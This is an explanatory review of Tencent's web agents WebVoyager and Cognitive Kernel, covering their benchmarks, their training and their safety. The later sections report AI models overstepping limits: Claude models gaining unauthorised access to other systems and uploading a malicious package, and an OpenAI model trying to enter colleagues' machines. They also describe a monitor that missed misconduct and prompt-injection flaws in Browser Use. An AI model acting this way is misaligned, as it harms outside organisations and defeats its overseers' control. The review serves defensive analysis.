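The original test scores an agent by whether it completes key nodes, the steps that any successful route should include. For example, to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, an agent must reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort the results, in any order. The best agent that Pan and colleagues tested completed 23.1% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that many valid routes did not include all the key nodes, so they had people judge the runs instead. Their 49.0% is therefore not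 comparable with the earlier 23.1%.

The human graders applied one of two rules, depending on whether they could see what a system had done. If they could, the system had to find the information on the required website and perform the necessary actions on the right elements. If they could not, its reply had to link to the correct pages, and those pages had to meet all the requirements. The second rule is easier in one respect, because the system need not show how it found the pages. But most of the assistants could not operate websites, so they could not complete tasks such as adding an item to a shopping cart. Others failed for reasons unrelated to browsing skill. Kimi could open only sites available in China, and Gemini looked for a playlist on YouTube when the task named SoundCloud.

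The agent from *WebCanvas* is a fairer comparison because it was built to operate websites. Zhang and colleagues reran it with GPT-4o and judged its runs by hand. They report that it did much better than the commercial assistants but not as well as Cognitive Kernel, and they left it out of the summary table. If it also beat Coze, Cognitive Kernel led its closest rival by fewer than seven tasks.

Cognitive Kernel came close to completing some of the tasks it failed. Asked to find more films by the director of *Smile* on TV Guide, it correctly identified Parker Finn but took the list of films from IMDb. In another task, it looked through several pages on Apple's website for a way to check an iPhone repair but ran out of steps.

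#### Documents

The document test comes from *DOCBENCH* (2024), which has 1,102 questions about 229 documents. Four of Cognitive Kernel's authors also worked on it. GPT-4o marked each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. Cognitive Kernel was level with Claude 3 Opus and 2.7 percentage points behind Kimi, a difference of about 30 questions. Some of the questions are about figures, so this is a good result for a system that cannot see images.

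#### Memory

Zhang and colleagues built the memory test themselves. They typed a set of messages into each system, opened a new chat and asked about something from the earlier messages. People wrote some of the test conversations and GPT-4o generated the rest. The detailed results include ChatGPT with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that scored far better than GPT-4o but does not appear in the summary table:

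| System | Human-written | Generated | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Kernel | 93.3% | 78.4% | 85.9% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o-mini | 73.3% | 75.9% | 74.6% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 60.0% | 58.6% | 59.3% |
| Cognitive Kernel with GPT-4o | 56.7% | 61.2% | 59.0% |
| Coze with GPT-4o | 83.3% | 32.8% | 58.1% |

The lead over the best rival is therefore about 11 points, not 27. Even that figure is generous, because the reported average gives the two question sets equal weight, while the percentages fit a test with 30 human-written questions and 116 generated ones. If every question counted equally, Cognitive Kernel would score 81.5% and GPT-4o-mini 75.3%, a difference of nine questions out of 146 overall and three out of 116 on the generated set.

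GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini because ChatGPT's memory often overwrote an old entry when the user said something merely similar. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in August 2024, when ChatGPT answered 57.7% of 97 questions correctly with GPT-4o and 71.1% with GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4o received the whole conversation history, it answered 91.8% correctly, but those histories were short. On histories of about 115,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 60.6%, so assistants need a way to select what to read.

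### Do the model and the system have to be trained together?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent works best when its model and system are closely integrated. Their main evidence is that Cognitive Kernel scored lower with GPT-4o, which they consider the stronger model overall, than with the tuned model. The difference was about 10 points on web tasks, 27 on memory and 31 on documents.

A simpler explanation is that the prompts suited only the tuned model, which had been trained on thousands of examples that used them, while GPT-4o had not. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o was not well aligned with their prompt, even though a person would find it clear. Rewriting the prompt for GPT-4o might have recovered much of the loss without any training.

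The results on documents fit this explanation best. GPT-4o answered 63.1% of the questions in ChatGPT but only 37.2% in Cognitive Kernel, so it failed many questions in Cognitive Kernel that it was able to answer. It scored about the same in both systems on memory, and slightly better in Cognitive Kernel on web tasks. GPT-4o also did better than the tuned model on generated questions about the order of past events, scoring 54.2% to the tuned model's 45.8%.

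Running Llama 3 in Cognitive Kernel before and after the tuning would have been a better test. The paper compares the system with an untuned Llama 3 on documents and reports a 22% relative improvement, which it credits to the system's design. But the untuned model was given text that a simple program had extracted from the PDF, so the comparison changed both the training and the system. The evidence shows that the tuning helped this system, but not that every agent needs a model trained for it.

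### The version published in 2025

A shorter version of the paper appeared in April 2025 in the demonstrations track of NAACL, a conference on language technology. Its abstract describes the design as "dynamic programming" instead of "model-centric". In computer science, dynamic programming normally means breaking a problem into overlapping parts and storing the solution to each. Cognitive Kernel does start tasks within tasks and store intermediate results, but the formulas are the same as before, so the new term does not describe a new method.

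The change to the memory test matters more. In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues say they used LongMemEval, with 500 conversations. Yet every score is identical to the one from the earlier in-house test, and the appendix still divides the test into human-written and generated questions. The generated part was probably an early form of LongMemEval, since the scores for ChatGPT and Coze are close to those in Wu and colleagues' small trial. The 85.9% score should not be compared with other systems' scores on the full benchmark.

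### Cognitive Kernel-Pro

In August 2025, Tencent researchers released a successor, described in *Cognitive Kernel-Pro*. A main agent now divides the work and passes parts of it to a web agent and a file agent. Each of these two is a Python function that takes a task in plain words and returns an answer with notes on what happened. The main agent keeps a running record of finished and planned steps, useful facts, and lessons from failed attempts. The system can also use screenshots, which the original could not. It can review an attempt and try again, or compare several attempts and choose the best.

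The researchers also trained a small model for it, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. They generated questions that require combining several sources and have short, stable answers, and added 300 questions from *DOCBENCH*. GPT-4.1 then produced the trajectories for the small model to imitate. On hard questions, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 hints and told it not to reveal them and to trust its tools if the tools and hints disagreed. They removed the hints before training. Giving hints yields more successful examples, but some of the steps may have depended on hints that the small model never saw.

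The main test was GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that can require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the team had not tuned, the system answered 57.6% of the questions correctly on its first try. With the tuned 8-billion-parameter model, it answered 32.7%. The Claude result shows that a strong general model can work well in such a system without being trained for it. The original paper's results with GPT-4o had seemed to cast doubt on this. The comparison does not show that tuning is useless, because Claude is a far more capable model than the smaller one.

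A revision in April 2026, the month after Tencent disbanded the lab, adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The method, a variant of GRPO, has the model try each task several times and rewards attempts that do better than the group's average. Because research tasks are long and a single reward at the end gives little guidance, the team also rewards milestones along the way. For each step $t$, the training signal is

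$$A_t = A_{\text{sub},t} + \lambda A_{\text{final}}$$

where $A_{\text{sub},t}$ measures how well the attempt did on the current milestone, $A_{\text{final}}$ how well it did on the whole task, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the final result. The method scales the two scores separately before adding them, so that large swings in the final reward do not drown out the milestones.

On 103 text-only GAIA questions, the share the model solved at least once in three tries rose from 47.6% to 52.7%. But on single tries, the first model trained with reinforcement learning scored 36.2%, down from 43.7% before. The researchers blame a change to Bing's firewall that disrupted browsing during the experiments, so the models may not have been tested under the same conditions.

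On xbench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 research questions, *Cognitive Kernel-Pro* reports that the single-try score rose from 20% to 45%. The higher score includes help from DeepVerifier, a 2026 follow-up that checks an agent's sources, reasoning and actions and gives feedback on what to fix. The paper gives no score for the earlier model with the same help, and the first model trained with reinforcement learning still scored 20% without it, so much of the gain may come from the checking. With three tries and no verifier, though, the score rose from 32% to 56%, which is better evidence that the training helped.

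## Acting without supervision: safeguards and risks

Both Tencent teams wanted agents that could finish tasks without human help, but they had people watch the agents during tests on real websites.

### What the agents could do on real sites

He et al. gave WebVoyager only tasks that need no login. In their ethics statement, they attribute this choice to complying with the websites' terms of service, but elsewhere in the paper they cite "technical limitations". Avoiding logins doesn't ensure compliance, since many sites also restrict automated visits without an account. The prompt also told the agent to avoid "useless web elements like Login, Sign-in, donation", which reads more like advice on saving steps than a safety rule. If the agent met a CAPTCHA, it was supposed to respect the site's rules and look for the information elsewhere. The researchers checked by hand that every task was harmless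 and monitored the runs to prevent harmful actions.

Most of WebVoyager's tasks only ask for information, but some of Cognitive Kernel's also required actions, such as buying a gift card. The system could not make the purchase without valid account information, so Zhang and colleagues counted the task as complete if it put the right card in the shopping cart and entered invented personal details, supplied with the task, in the correct boxes on the checkout page. They too watched the sessions closely to make sure the system did not harm the websites' owners.

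The published success rates therefore come from runs in which somebody was ready to intervene. Neither paper reports how often anyone did, or any other measure of safety, such as the number of unwanted downloads or of private details typed in the wrong place. The task success rate doesn't show whether an agent acted safely, because an agent can do something harmful and still reach a correct answer.

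### The researchers' own warnings

Hongliang He and colleagues warn that an agent like WebVoyager might download malicious content or type confidential information into a public website. It might also send fake requests to a site's servers or generate fake user activity, which could harm the site's owner. They call for substantial safety checks before anyone uses such agents outside research.

Filling in a checkout page with invented details is a mild form of that fake activity. A few supervised tests do little damage, but a widely used agent that did this could leave shops with many abandoned carts and false names.

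The warning about private information applies even without an attacker. In their analysis of failures, He and colleagues note that the agent sometimes typed into the wrong text box on pages with several. The browser raised no error, because typing there was a valid action. In a recipe search, this mistake wastes a step or produces a wrong answer, but it could disclose a home address or card number to strangers if the agent were entering one.

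### Cognitive Kernel's containers

Cognitive Kernel needs more safeguards than WebVoyager because it handles the user's files and past conversations and runs code that its own model writes. Zhang and colleagues divided the system into five Docker containers, which are isolated environments for running software. One holds the user interface, another runs the model's plans, and the other three handle web browsing, the databases and the language model. By default, nothing inside the containers can affect the rest of the user's computer. The container that runs the plans can read local files but cannot change them, which limits the damage from harmful code. Zhang and colleagues say that they had seen no harm from normal use and that this restriction is mainly a defence against deliberate attacks.

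A user can weaken the isolation by connecting a folder on the computer to a container, for example to debug the program, which lets Cognitive Kernel access that folder directly. Even with the default settings, an agent that can read a bank statement and type into a website could leak the statement, because read-only access only stops it from altering or deleting documents. Containers also do not prevent mistakes on the web, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

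The abstract of the Cognitive Kernel paper says that everyone can deploy the system "privately and securely". The privacy claim is reasonable because users can run the open model on their own machines, whereas WebVoyager sent its screenshots to OpenAI or Anthropic. The security claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The introduction recommends the system for research only, at the user's own risk, and a disclaimer at the end warns that the system might access confidential information on the host computer or download malicious content. These warnings are sensible for a research prototype. The disclaimer also states that Cognitive Kernel is not an official Tencent product.

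### Why a web page can mislead an agent

Security researchers have since studied prompt injection, in which text on a web page changes what the agent does. Neither Tencent paper discusses this problem. It arises because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the page's contents together as one input, and nothing in that input reliably separates instructions from material the model is only supposed to read. The model has to work out from wording and context whose instructions to follow, and it can get this wrong. Screenshots do not remove the problem, because a multimodal model also reads the words in a picture.

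An agent has to follow instructions on a page that help with the user's task, such as a hotel site's request to choose a check-in date before searching. It also has to disregard instructions that serve somebody else, which can look much the same.

Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, call prompt injection the most pervasive threat to browsing agents in practice. They examined the code of Browser Use, which they chose partly for its high reported score on the WebVoyager task set. That score contains no information about security. The researchers found two serious flaws:

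- The program had a list of websites that the agent was allowed to visit, but an attacker could get around it. Mudryi and colleagues rated this flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and described the list as the project's only security mechanism.
- A malicious page could induce the agent to give away the user's login details. They rated this flaw 8.8.

Browser Use tried to protect passwords by giving the model placeholders and filling in the real values only when it carried out an action. Mudryi and colleagues regard this as a workaround, since the agent still acts with the user's full credentials. They expect closed agents to have similar weaknesses because many have similar designs. This is plausible, but they inspected the code of only one agent, in a 2025 version.

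Developers can defend against malicious text in web pages by marking page content as untrusted or having a second model look for suspicious text. In one set of tests, adding such a detector cut the success rate of attacks from about 25% to 8%. That is a large improvement, but 8% is still too high for an agent that visits hundreds of pages a day with access to someone's email.

A stricter design splits the agent into a planner, which makes the decisions and sees only trusted information, and an executor, which handles everything else. Mudryi and colleagues cite a system of this kind that reduced successful attacks to zero in benchmarks. This design would be difficult to apply to WebVoyager, which chooses every action by looking at the current page. Cognitive Kernel appears to have the necessary split, because it browses in a separate perception task and passes back a summary. But the same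 model does both jobs, and the summary may carry over whatever misled it on the page. Neither team tested its agent against prompt injection, so there is no measurement of how vulnerable either agent was.

### Live internet access in 2026

WebVoyager and Cognitive Kernel were routinely tested on the live web, but some AI companies have since become more cautious about internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. They happened during hacking tests of models far stronger than those behind Tencent's agents, run without the usual cyber safeguards. The models had been told they were offline, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software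 repository, and 15 systems installed it. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports OpenAI's decision to keep its frontier models offline during training, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the wider policy of containing models during research. Models instructed to hack are a poor guide to how agents behave on everyday web tasks, and Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI's rule concerns training, so it does not rule out testing a finished web agent on real sites. It does conflict with the way Tencent trained Cognitive Kernel, whose second stage used records of the system working online. For testing, developers can now use Microsoft's offline copies of the 15 WebVoyager sites, which avoid any harm to the sites' owners.

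### How much to leave to the agent

Zhang and colleagues argue that autopilots are preferable because a copilot leaves people with most of the work. An agent that kept stopping for permission would return much of that work to the user. The argument is hard to fault for most WebVoyager tasks. Looking up a recipe, for example, commits the user to nothing, and the user can try again if the answer is wrong.

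The argument is weaker for Zhang and colleagues' own example, an invitation that the autopilot both writes and sends, because nobody can take back an email once the wrong person has read it. A natural compromise is for the agent to work alone until it reaches an action with real consequences, such as sending a message or paying for something, and then ask the user. Mudryi and colleagues recommend something similar for risky combinations of actions, such as reading a private document and then posting to an outside site.

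Such actions are hard to recognise. A button marked "Continue" may open another page or place an order, and a model that misreads pages will sometimes confuse the two. Mudryi and colleagues describe a separate program that checks each proposed action against fixed rules and blocks any that break them. This is more dependable than the model's own judgment, but developers have to write the rules in advance for websites they may never have seen.

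Asking the user to confirm an action doesn't catch every mistake. If an agent picked the wrong month in a calendar, as WebVoyager once did, and then asked whether to book the January flight the user wanted, the user would probably say yes. Showing the completed form would be safer than relying on the agent's description of it. People who are asked often also tend to start approving requests without reading them, which is a good reason to save requests for actions that matter.

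Automatic monitoring interrupts the user less. OpenAI's Operator had a second model that watched for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task. OpenAI later tested new monitoring by replaying work in which a model built for long tasks had taken unwanted actions. The new monitoring caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model noticed that a computing resource was missing, logged in to other machines and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. That seems more serious than "low severity" suggests. Monitors can also be misled. Anthropic found that one type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

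*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale of autonomy so that developers can choose a level deliberately. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, an approver is consulted only at certain points, and an observer can watch and stop the agent but does not otherwise intervene. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can be designed to ask for approval. A weak agent can also be left to act alone, which is roughly what happened in 2024.

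In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that the more control people give an AI agent, the greater the risks to people. They oppose systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits. Cognitive Kernel writes its own code but runs it in containers that set limits, so it's debatable whether the objection applies.

Little of this debate concerns the two Tencent systems specifically. Mudryi and colleagues discuss WebVoyager as an earlier agent and a source of benchmark scores, but they tested a different agent, Browser Use. On the five-level scale, WebVoyager's user would be an observer, because none of the agent's seven actions lets it ask a question before it has finished. Adding an eighth action for asking questions would be a small change to the program, but the model would still have to use it at the right times.
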